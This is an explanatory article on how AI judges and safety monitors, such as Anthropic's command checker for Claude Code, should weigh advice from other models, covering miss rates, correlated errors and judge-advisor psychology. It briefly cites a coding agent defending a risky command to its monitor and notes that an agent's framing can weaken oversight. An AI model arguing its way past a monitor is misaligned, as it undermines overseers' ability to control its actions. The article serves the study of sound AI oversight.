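# When AI overseers should follow or discard evaluation advice from other models

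## What evaluation advice is and how its use is measured

An AI overseer is a model that judges the work of other models. Most overseers are large language models, the type of system behind chatbots, and researchers call these AI judges. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample instructions for the common formats, in which the judge scores a single answer (for instance from 1 to 10), picks the better of two answers, or marks an answer against a reference answer. Other overseers only accept or reject an answer.

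Developers use overseers to grade thousands of benchmark answers and to train new models. In training, a reward model scores or ranks answers, and the new model learns from these ratings. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's developer used a reward model for tasks whose results are hard to verify.

Overseers also check systems already in use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user's permission first, and users approved 97 percent of these requests. Since August 2026, a second model has allowed or blocked the commands by default on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Before the change, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and had one clearly dangerous command inserted into each session. The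 testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, while the AI check blocked 89 percent of them. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless.

An overseer can still lack information it needs to judge well, such as the right answer or a clear standard. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), AI judges marked 4,530 answers to questions about perovskites, a class of solar-cell materials. Of these answers, 20.4 percent were correct, and one judge with the answer key put the share at 20.1 percent. Without the key, marking became far less accurate, and the differences between judges were small by comparison. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports a similar result on seven public benchmarks. Across three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold, the information given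 to a judge mattered more than the choice of judge.

Much of the work that models now produce has no answer key, and people cannot write keys and comments as fast as the work arrives, but another model can. That model is the advisor, and the keys and comments it writes are its advice, which may be wrong.

### The forms of advice

Suppose a model has written a function that averages a list of numbers, and an overseer must accept or reject it. The simplest advice is a verdict or score, such as "reject" or "3 out of 10". It gives no reasons, so the overseer can only weigh the advisor's track record against its own opinion.

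A reference answer is a solution that the advisor offers as correct, here a second function that the overseer can compare with the first. The comparison is easier when a question has one right answer than when a good solution can look quite unlike the reference. Overseers do not always use the reference they receive. In an experiment described in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced the reference answer with a wrong one and asked AI judges to grade against it. The judges graded much less reliably because they fell back on what they already believed.

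A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "Does the function return 5 for the list 2, 4, 9?" and "Does it handle an empty list?" In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say the criteria should be explicit, independent of one another and separately checkable. In the most fine-grained rubrics, every item is a yes/no question, so the overseer only decides whether each criterion is met. All of this assumes that the criteria are the right ones, and a judge can do worse with a poor rubric than with none.

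A critique is a written account of faults, such as "On an empty list the function divides by zero." The overseer can test that claim by running the function on an empty list. OpenAI has an AI code reviewer that writes such comments for programmers, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that programmers changed their code after 52.7 percent of its comments. This figure measures the comments' influence rather than their accuracy, since a programmer may act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one.

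An advisor may also argue for one side, as in "Accept it, since the task never mentioned empty lists." Unlike in a critique, the advisor starts with the conclusion and looks for reasons to support it. Sometimes the advisor is the model under review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a coding agent that defends a risky command by saying "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier".

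### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists measured the influence of advice on people long before AI judges existed. Their standard tool is the judge-advisor experiment, in which the "judge" is the person who decides. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) reports a typical one with 30 students and 15 questions about historical dates.

1. The students answered all the questions alone. Asked when the Suez Canal first opened, a student might type 1905.
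2. The questions came round again. Beside each one the student now saw the earlier estimate and an advisor's estimate, say 1830, which the computer had drawn at random from 50 estimates by other people.
3. The student gave a final estimate, free to use the advice or not.

The students were not told the correct answers during the task. Each final estimate with an above-average accuracy score earned a small bonus, so they had a reason to use the advice well. The first estimate matters most for measurement, because without it a final answer close to the advice could be a coincidence.

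The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a person first estimates 60, receives advice of 80 and settles on 66, they have moved 6 of a possible 20 points, so the weight on the advice is 6/20 = 0.3. The final estimate is a weighted average of the advice and the first estimate: 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it, and 0.5 means they settled halfway between their first estimate and the advice.

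*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) uses this form. Yaniv uses the absolute value of each difference, which changes the result only when someone moves away from the advice. In the example, a final estimate of 54 gives −0.3 with signs and a misleading 0.3 without them. The choice hardly mattered in Yaniv's data, where more than 95 percent of final estimates fell between the first estimate and the advice. When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is undefined even if the advice made the person much more confident.

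The same average weight can result from very different behaviour. The mean is 0.3 if ten people each move 30 percent of the way towards the advice, but also if three adopt it outright and seven ignore it. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model advice taking in two stages. The person first decides whether to decline, adopt or compromise, and then chooses a weight between 0 and 1 only if they compromise.

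The weight also doesn't show whether the person moved far enough. For the Suez question, a weight of 0.48 would have landed on the true year, 1869, but nobody could have known that beforehand. The weight has to be compared with how much weight an advisor of that accuracy deserves, and *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on the subject, points out that many experiments never work this out. The right amount ranges from zero for a random number generator to more than equal weight for an expert who is usually closer to the truth than the person being advised. Egocentric discounting, the common human habit of giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, can only be identified by making this comparison.

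### Accept-or-reject verdicts

Much oversight ends in a yes-or-no verdict, which the formula handles poorly. If accept is coded as 1 and reject as 0, the weight is undefined when the overseer's first verdict agrees with the advice. When they disagree, the weight can only be 0 or 1, and its average is the share of disagreements in which the overseer switched. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on people with AI advice, object that a switching rate ignores whether the advice was correct. An overseer who always gives in to bad advice would therefore get a very high score.

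The remedy is to bring in the truth. When the first verdict and the advice disagree, one of them is right, and four things can happen. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists them under other names:

| First verdict | Advice | Final verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | wrong verdict corrected |
| wrong | right | wrong | good advice refused |
| right | wrong | right | bad advice resisted |
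| right | wrong | wrong | right verdict spoiled |

Cases where the overseer and advisor agree don't show whether the overseer relied on the advice, since an overseer who keeps the shared verdict may not have looked at it. If overseers never abandon a verdict that the advisor shares, the advice's total effect on accuracy is the number of wrong verdicts it corrects minus the number of right verdicts it makes wrong.

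Suppose an overseer judges 100 pieces of work and gets 70 right. Its advisor gets 80 right: 20 of the 30 that the overseer got wrong, and 60 of the 70 that it got right. Following the advice would therefore correct 20 of the overseer's verdicts and make 10 others wrong. If the overseer follows it on 12 of those 20 and 5 of those 10, it ends with 77 right. The advice helped, even though the overseer would have got 80 right by copying the advisor every time.

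Accuracy has a blind spot of its own, because it lumps together two kinds of mistake. The hit rate is the share of flawed work that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound work that it wrongly rejects. (Statisticians use the terms sensitivity and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, define them with "correct" as the positive case, so the hit rate is their specificity and the false-alarm rate is one minus their sensitivity.)

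In Anthropic's early tests of its command checker, the overseer missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, a hit rate of 83 percent, and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Now suppose that one action in a thousand is dangerous. This overseer would be right about 99.6 percent of the time, and an overseer that approved everything would be right 99.9 percent of the time. By accuracy alone the useless one wins. (With only 52 cases the hit rate is itself a rough figure.)

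The same two errors, misses and false alarms, distort benchmark scores. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that catches 70 percent of wrong answers (its hit rate) and wrongly flags 10 percent of correct ones (its false-alarm rate). If half of a model's answers are correct, this judge passes 90 percent of the correct answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones, for a score of 60 percent. A model that is right 90 percent of the time scores 84 percent. The weaker model gains ten points and the stronger one loses six, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 24.

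An overseer's hit rate and false-alarm rate usually rise and fall together. The first stage of Anthropic's checker, a quick filter told to block when in doubt, missed only 6.6 percent of the dangerous cases but wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. A slower second look at whatever the filter had flagged cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but let more dangerous cases through. Advice can also shift both rates. A critic that finds fault with everything will raise them both, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Trębacz and colleagues say that automatic checks used in training should catch as many errors as possible and may be over-sensitive, while a reviewer that programmers use every day must avoid false alarms or they will stop using it.

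### With and without the advice

Whether advice helps depends on the overseer's accuracy as well as the advisor's. Suppose an advisor is right on 80 of 100 cases and its mistakes are independent of the overseer's. If the overseer is right on 60 cases on its own, the advice could correct 32 of its mistakes and spoil 12 of its correct verdicts. If the overseer is right on 90, the advice could correct 8 mistakes and spoil 18 correct verdicts. If each overseer adopts the advisor's verdict in half of their disagreements, the weaker one has a net gain of 10 correct verdicts and the stronger one a net loss of 5.

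*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports this reversal in more than ten million trials that gave twelve language models candidate answers from outside. The same evidence went from helpful to harmful as the receiving model became more competent. A result for one overseer therefore does not carry over to a stronger one. Each overseer has to be tested both with and without the advice, and the advice degrades oversight if the overseer does worse with it.

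This comparison is cleaner for language models than for people. A person who has committed to a first estimate may cling to it, and can't be made to forget the advice. A model can judge the same case in two separate runs, one with the advice and one without. Researchers can also keep the judge-advisor format and control what the model sees of its own first answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) includes conditions that hide this answer, and compares the model's change in confidence after advice with the change that would be correct under probability theory. Measuring confidence captures some of the detail that is lost when researchers record only whether the model switched between two options.

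Anthropic ran a with-and-without comparison while designing its command checker. In the released version, the overseer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Adding the agent's own messages and the output of its tools made the overseer worse at catching cases where the agent had overstepped. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less chance to influence the overseer. But Anthropic added the messages and tool output together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the decline came from the agent's arguments. Engineers also tried removing the user's messages, leaving only the commands. That overseer missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

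## How much weight advice deserves

A with-and-without test measures how advice changed an overseer's accuracy. Probability theory can also give the right weight for advice beforehand, based on the overseer's accuracy, the advisor's accuracy and the extent to which they make the same mistakes. People easily forget to account for shared mistakes, and language models have many of them.

### The best weight for a numerical estimate

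Suppose an overseer and an advisor both score an essay, and the final score is a weighted average with weight w on the advisor's score. Let J and A be the standard deviations (typical sizes) of the overseer's and the advisor's errors. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and close to 1 if they nearly always err together. Assume for now that neither is biased, so each one's errors average to zero over many essays.

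The error of the final score is (1 − w) times the overseer's error plus w times the advisor's. Squaring it and averaging over many essays gives

expected squared error = (1 − w)²J² + w²A² + 2w(1 − w)rJA

The last term comes from the mistakes that the two share. As w changes, the whole expression traces a parabola, a U-shaped curve, with its lowest point at

w* = (J² − rJA) / (J² + A² − 2rJA)

At w = 0 the expected squared error is J², the overseer's own. The error is a parabola in w with its minimum at w*, so it returns to J² at 2w*. Any weight between 0 and 2w* therefore reduces the expected error, and an overseer that gives good advice too little weight still gets part of the benefit. Above 2w*, the expected error is larger than if the overseer had ignored the advice.

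If the errors are independent, the best weight simplifies to J² / (J² + A²), where J² is the overseer's error variance and A² is the advisor's. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) derive this version in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*. When the overseer's error variance is three times the advisor's, the advice deserves a weight of 0.75, and when the variances are equal it deserves 0.5. Even a very inaccurate advisor with independent errors deserves a little weight.

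Now take an advisor whose typical error is twice the overseer's, with J = 1 and A = 2:

| Weight on advice | Squared error, independent errors | Squared error, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

If the errors are independent, the optimal weight w* is 0.2, which cuts the overseer's squared error by a fifth. Any weight above 0.4 is worse than ignoring the advice, so an overseer that simply averages the advice with its own estimate raises its squared error from 1 to 1.25.

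With r = 0.5, the advice deserves no weight. When the overseer's score is one point too high, the advisor's score is on average also one point too high. The advisor's scores then scatter around the overseer's score rather than the truth, so they can't help correct it. The same happens whenever r equals J/A. If r is higher, w* is negative and the overseer should in theory move away from the advice, but that would require a very good estimate of r.

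If two models are equally accurate, the best weight for each is 0.5 for any correlation r between their errors below 1. At r = 1, the weight makes no difference. The benefit of averaging shrinks as r rises, because averaging multiplies the squared error by (1 + r)/2. This factor is 0.5 if the errors are independent, 0.7 if r = 0.4, and 0.95 if r = 0.9.

A constant bias in the advisor lowers the best weight further. If its scores are on average b points too high, the expected squared error grows by w²b² and the denominator of w* by b². If J = A = 1 and the errors are independent, the best weight is 1/2 without bias, 1/3 with a bias of 1 and 1/6 with a bias of 2. An overseer that knows the bias can subtract it and return to 1/2, but it needs some cases with known answers to measure the bias.

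No choice of weights corrects a bias that both models share. If both score two points too high, so does every weighted average of them. Yaniv et al. (2012) make a similar point about averaging many opinions, which reduces random error but approaches the truth only if the bias is small. AI judges seem to share biases. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared AI judges with human raters on seven sets of work graded by level, including learners' essays and chatbot replies. On six of the seven, three language models and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text, all gave lower grades on average than the human raters did. This may be because the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out.

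### Averaging, choosing and weighting

An overseer rarely knows J, A and r. It can average the two estimates without knowing them, or, if it has a rough idea of whether it or the adviser is more accurate, it can choose one estimate and ignore the other.

Averaging works because errors on opposite sides of the truth cancel. Larrick and Soll (2006) call this situation bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*. If the truth is 100, estimates of 90 and 120 are off by 10 and 20, but their average is off by only 5. Estimates of 110 and 120 don't bracket the truth, and their average is off by 15, the mean of the two errors. So averaging is never worse than picking one estimate at random, though it can be worse than picking the better one. Larrick and Soll found that people often overlook the benefit of bracketing and expect the average of two opinions to be only as accurate as the average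 judge.

In Soll and Larrick's PAR model (2009), whether to average two opinions or choose one depends on the probability of detecting who is more accurate, the size of the difference in ability, and the redundancy of the two opinions. As Bednarik and Schultze summarise it, averaging works better in most situations, but choosing works better when one side is much more accurate and it is easy to tell which. The advantage of choosing grows if the two share a bias.

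Bednarik and Schultze add a third strategy, weighting, which people used in more than 30 percent of cases in Soll and Larrick's experiments. With perfect knowledge of the two error variances, weighting does at least as well as the other two strategies. The table applies Bednarik and Schultze's formulas to an overseer that overestimates the advisor's error variance, relative to its own, by a factor of three. It assumes that the errors are independent and unbiased and that the overseer's own squared error is 1.

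| Advisor's true error variance | Averaging | Choosing | Imperfect weighting | Perfect weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Each strategy other than perfect weighting does best in some cases. When the advisor is far better (0.25), the overseer still recognises this, so choosing picks the better estimate, while weighting gives the advice 57 percent of the weight instead of the 80 percent it deserves. When the advisor is somewhat better or equally good, the overseer wrongly prefers its own estimate. Choosing gains nothing in these cases, and averaging does best because it doesn't depend on how the overseer rates itself. When the advisor is much worse, averaging does harm, and even badly calibrated weighting gets most of the possible benefit.

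The same threefold mistake in the advisor's favour would be more serious in the last row. The overseer would give the advice a weight of 0.43, just past the break-even point of 0.4, and its squared error would rise to 1.06.

Bednarik and Schultze found that weighting is more accurate than averaging once the difference in ability is at least moderate and the overseer has a rough idea of it. If the overseer's typical error is 50 percent larger than the advisor's, weighting is still more accurate when the overseer misjudges the ratio of the variances by half in either direction. The overseer has only one ratio to estimate with a single advisor, but errors in the weights add up with many advisors, which is why it is so hard to improve on a simple average of many forecasts.

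Some overseers can only average their own estimate with the advisor's or choose one of the two. For them, averaging beats keeping their own estimate as long as the advisor's error variance is less than three times the overseer's. If the advisor's error variance is less than a third of the overseer's, adopting the advice outright beats averaging. Both limits assume independent errors. If the errors correlate at 0.4, the upper limit falls from 3 to about 1.9.

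### Updating on a verdict

Advice can make an overseer more or less confident, even though its verdict can't fall halfway between accept and reject. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change. In the rule's simplest form, which uses odds, the overseer multiplies its odds of being right by the chance of receiving this advice if it is right, divided by the chance of receiving it if it is wrong.

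Suppose an overseer is 80 percent confident that a piece of work is sound, which is odds of 4 to 1. An independent advisor that is right 70 percent of the time, on both sound and flawed work, rejects it. The chance of a rejection is 30 percent if the work is sound and 70 percent if it is flawed, so the new odds are 4 × 30/70, or about 1.7 to 1, which is a probability of 63 percent. The overseer should keep its verdict but with less confidence, which may matter if it passes doubtful cases to a person. If the advisor had agreed, the odds would have risen to 4 × 70/30, or about 9.3 to 1, and the confidence to 90 percent.

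An overseer should let an independent advisor of this kind overturn its verdict only if the advisor's accuracy exceeds the overseer's confidence in that case. The 70 percent advisor should change the verdict of an overseer that is 60 percent confident, but not of one that is 80 percent confident. This assumes the overseer is calibrated, meaning that it is right on about 80 percent of the cases where it reports 80 percent confidence. Separately, AI judges often don't follow Bayes' rule.

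An advisor that is right half the time deserves no weight. It rejects sound and flawed work equally often, so its verdict multiplies the overseer's odds by 50/50, or 1, which leaves them unchanged. An advisor that is right only 30 percent of the time would be more useful, because an overseer that knew this could reverse the advisor's verdicts and be right 70 percent of the time.

If half of the work is flawed, an advisor with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 50 percent is also right 70 percent of the time. Its "reject" is weak evidence because it rejects so much, and would lower an overseer's confidence that work is sound only from 80 percent to 69 percent. Its "accept" is strong evidence, and an overseer that was 80 percent confident of a flaw should lower that confidence to 44 percent and change its verdict. Strictly speaking, an advisor is worthless when its hit rate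 equals its false-alarm rate.

Shared mistakes weaken a verdict as they weaken a score. Let p and q be the two error rates and r the correlation between the errors, with each error counted as 1 and each correct verdict as 0. The share of cases on which both are wrong is

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for the case in which two models accept the same false claim. Here the overseer is wrong on 200 of 1,000 cases and the advisor on 300. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 60 cases, but if the errors correlate at 0.4, both are wrong on 133. The advisor then contradicts only 67 of the overseer's 200 mistakes, instead of 140. An overseer that starts at 80 percent should end up as follows.

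| | Independent errors | r = 0.4 | r = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor agrees | 90% | 83% | 80% |
| Advisor disagrees | 63% | 71% | 80% |

At a correlation of 0.58 the advisor is still right 70 percent of the time, yet its verdict is worth nothing to this overseer.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Two large comparisons from 2025 found that language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random picks. Pairs from the same company agreed more, as did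 pairs of accurate models, even those from different companies and with different architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that compares two models' agreement with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five accuracy bands and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

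Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. With the judged model's accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67 percent of those from the more capable Llama-3.1-70B.

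An overseer needs to know how often two overseers are wrong on the same cases, which the correlation r measures, rather than how often they choose the same wrong option. An accept-or-reject verdict has only one way to be wrong, so any two overseers that are both wrong agree. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured r for 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average over all pairs was 0.46 on a mixture of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. These models were answering questions, not judging anyone's work.

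In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found about the same for models acting as judges. Nine somewhat older models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39. It rose to 0.46 when the judges reasoned step by step before answering, and was 0.44 when they picked the better of two chatbot answers.

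Difficulty for humans accounts for little of the correlation between judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree, the correlation dropped to 0.06. The cause hardly matters for how much weight advice deserves, since an advisor that fails on the same hard cases as the overseer is no help on them.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether a different kind of judge would make errors on different items. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven graded sets and checked three language models' verdicts on the same 84 items. Of these 252 verdicts, 96.0 percent repeated Jev's wrong answer. They estimated that independent errors would give a rate of 50.3 percent, based on how often each language model gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and correct grade. For a second classifier,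 Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent.

Some of these shared "errors" may be due to incorrect labels. Among items graded by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the graders disagreed about. The pattern also did not hold for the Decider on the learners' essays, where the language models repeated its confident errors no more often than the baseline predicts. Shared training data is a plausible reason why such different systems make the same errors. The Decider's developer used labels from an OpenAI model in training, but Jev's training data are secret, and Rao and Callison-Burch could not separate this explanation from the others.

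### Why agreement between similar models is weak evidence

An advisor's agreement supports a verdict only to the extent that the advisor would have disagreed if the verdict were wrong. Agreement from a second run of the same model is the weakest kind, because that run may repeat the first one's mistakes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered the same difficult science and mathematics questions 50 times each. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time on 77 percent of the science questions, and 48 percent of those consistent answers were wrong. Across all the models and benchmarks, consistency had only a weak positive correlation with correctness.

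Different models do better than that, though not by as much as their number suggests. A standard formula from survey statistics converts k correlated opinions into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli's nine judges amount to only 2.2 independent votes because their votes are correlated (r = 0.39). Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. An overseer and one advisor with that correlation have 1.4 votes between them. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was wrong 37 percent of the time.

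Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge fixed claims as true or false in a single word, without reasoning. They adjusted the models' thresholds to remove a strong tendency to accept claims. On simple factual statements, less than 3 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. On three harder datasets, the typical share ranged from 8 to 37 percent. An overseer that treats an advisor's agreement as confirmation would accept all of these false claims.

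Taking the advisor from another company, the usual remedy, helps less than one would hope. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Gorbett and colleagues also read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one method, moving to a different model family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

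The formula for joint errors explains why. In the one-word answers, both models accepted 13.3 percent of the false claims. Independent errors at the same error rates would have produced 9.3 points of this, and the correlation added only 4.0. Replacing the advisor with a more accurate one can therefore reduce joint errors more than replacing it with a less similar one. But similarity itself makes an advisor less useful when the overseer is already good, because the overseer needs an advisor that is right on the few cases it gets wrong.

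When the best model gets a question wrong, another model often gets it right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5 percent right. A majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3 percent right, because models that erred on a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. In Chen's harder benchmark, the best model was right on 85 percent of the questions and at least one model was right on 97 percent. On the easier mixture, where there was less to gain, Chen tried four automatic methods of using the question to predict which model to trust, and none reliably beat always using the best one.

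Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the labels of weaker ones, which is a form of advice. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 once they accounted for the gap in accuracy between the two models.

Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) argue in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* that people also undervalue independent opinions because these seem to conflict, and become more confident when interdependent opinions agree. As a result, people can be more confident in their less accurate judgments. An overseer that counts how many models agree without checking how similar they are could make the same mistake.

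## How people weigh advice and judge advisors

If an advisor is as accurate as the person who receives the advice, the best weight for the advice is one half. In experiments, people usually give it about a third. They adjust the weight for how good an advisor seems, but too little, so they underuse good advisors and can rely too much on bad ones. Nearly all the evidence comes from judge-advisor experiments about simple quantities such as dates, distances or the number of coins in a jar.

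### How much weight people give

In one of the founding experiments, Harvey and Fischer (1997) had participants learn to predict a quantity from related signals and revise each prediction after seeing an advisor's recommendation. Yaniv reports that they moved about 20 to 30 percent of the way towards the recommendation. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked participants for the dates of historical events and varied the quality of the advisors. Participants gave good advisors more weight than poor ones, but gave both less than they deserved.

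Yaniv's later experiment, with 30 students and the Suez Canal question, measured how much this habit hurts accuracy. The advisors were other students, who were slightly more accurate than the participants, with an average error of 50 years compared with 56. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5. Yaniv also used the true dates to calculate the best weight for each answer, and these weights averaged 0.44.

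Even so, the advice cut the average error from 56 to 45 years. Adding 0.17 to every weight, the difference between 0.44 and 0.27, would have cut it only to about 43. The loss is this small because error follows the U-shaped curve described in the previous section. If two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, a weight of 0.27 achieves 79 percent of the reduction in squared error that a weight of 0.5 would. Discounting advice loses more accuracy when the advisor is better. If the advisor's typical error is half the person's, a weight of 0.27 achieves only 56 percent of the possible reduction.

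Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39 percent of the way towards the advice. The figure depended on how the experimenters had described the advisor:

| Description of the advisor suggests | Average movement towards the advice |
|---|---|
| low quality | 32% |
| neutral quality | 37% |
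| high quality | 48% |

In the main analysis, only this description predicted how much weight people gave the advice independently of the other factors. Age, gender and the individualism of the participants' culture made no difference. Bailey and colleagues left the advice's accuracy out of that analysis because they could establish it for only about a third of the results.

People clearly give better advisors more weight, but the weight varies only within a narrow range. An expert deserves more than half of the weight, while an advisor whose typical error is three times the person's own deserves only 0.1, if their errors are independent. A weight of 0.32 is too low for a peer, but giving it to such a poor advisor would raise the person's squared error by 38 percent compared with ignoring the advice.

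The true averages may be somewhat lower. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies reporting low weights had gone unpublished, and a standard correction reduces the three figures to 29, 36 and 41 percent. Many experiments also count a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average. How far people move depends on the type of question too. When experimenters described the advisor neutrally, people moved 35 percent of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55 percent on subjective or uncertain ones, such as ratings or forecasts.

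### Declining, adopting and compromising

Few people use a weight close to the average. In Yaniv's experiment, 58 percent of the weights were 0.3 or lower, 22 percent were 0.7 or higher, and only 20 percent were in between.

Himmelstein and Budescu's two-stage model separates the decision to decline advice, adopt it or compromise from the size of the compromise. Statisticians call models of this kind hurdle models. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues fitted a "dual hurdle" model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare, but the studies differed a great deal. In some, people declined advice more often than they compromised.

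The mixture affects accuracy. Suppose again that a person and an advisor are equally accurate and err independently. Someone who always moves 30 percent of the way toward the advice cuts their squared error by 42 percent. Someone who adopts the advice in a random 30 percent of cases and otherwise ignores it has the same average weight but gains nothing, because swapping one estimate for an equally good one cancels no errors. An average weight of 0.3 can therefore produce most of the possible benefit or none of it.

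### Why people discount advice

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's. A student who answered 1905 for the Suez Canal remembers a reason for that answer but doesn't know why the advisor said 1830. This fits the finding that the more knowledgeable half of the students, who presumably had more reasons to recall, gave the advice a weight of 0.20, while the other half gave it 0.33. It also fits Yaniv et al.'s finding that people who have not yet formed an opinion combine other people's opinions with little bias.

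Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*. Participants estimated the life expectancy in eight countries. They then saw each of their answers next to one supposedly from another participant, and could revise their own. On one or two questions, the researchers secretly presented the participant's real answer as the other person's, and a different number as the participant's own. If people favour the answer they have reasons for, they should give this "advice" a weight above one half.

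| Experiment | Weight on ordinary advice | Weight on their own answer, presented as advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Own" answer invented | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 2. "Own" answer taken from another question | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3. As in 2, with both numbers lowered by one | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 4. As in 3, with instructions to hurry | 0.16 | 0.22 |

In all four experiments, participants favoured the number labelled as their own. In the first three, they still gave their real answer more weight than ordinary advice. Trouche and colleagues suggest that repetition explains this extra weight, since people tend to believe a statement more when they have met it before. The ordinary advice was the correct answer, so the best weight for it would have been 1, though participants had no way to know that.

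The experiments show that people discount advice even without better reasons for their own answer, but reasons may still add to the effect. The analysis leaves out the 16 to 32 percent of participants who said afterwards that they had noticed a switch, and people with clear reasons for an answer may be the most likely to notice. People also have few reasons to begin with for a guess at life expectancy in Brazil. Another possibility is that people quickly invent reasons for whatever they take to be their own answer. Trouche and colleagues tried to rule this out with the instruction to hurry, which did not reduce the discounting. But the instruction saved only about a second per answer, so it is a weak test.

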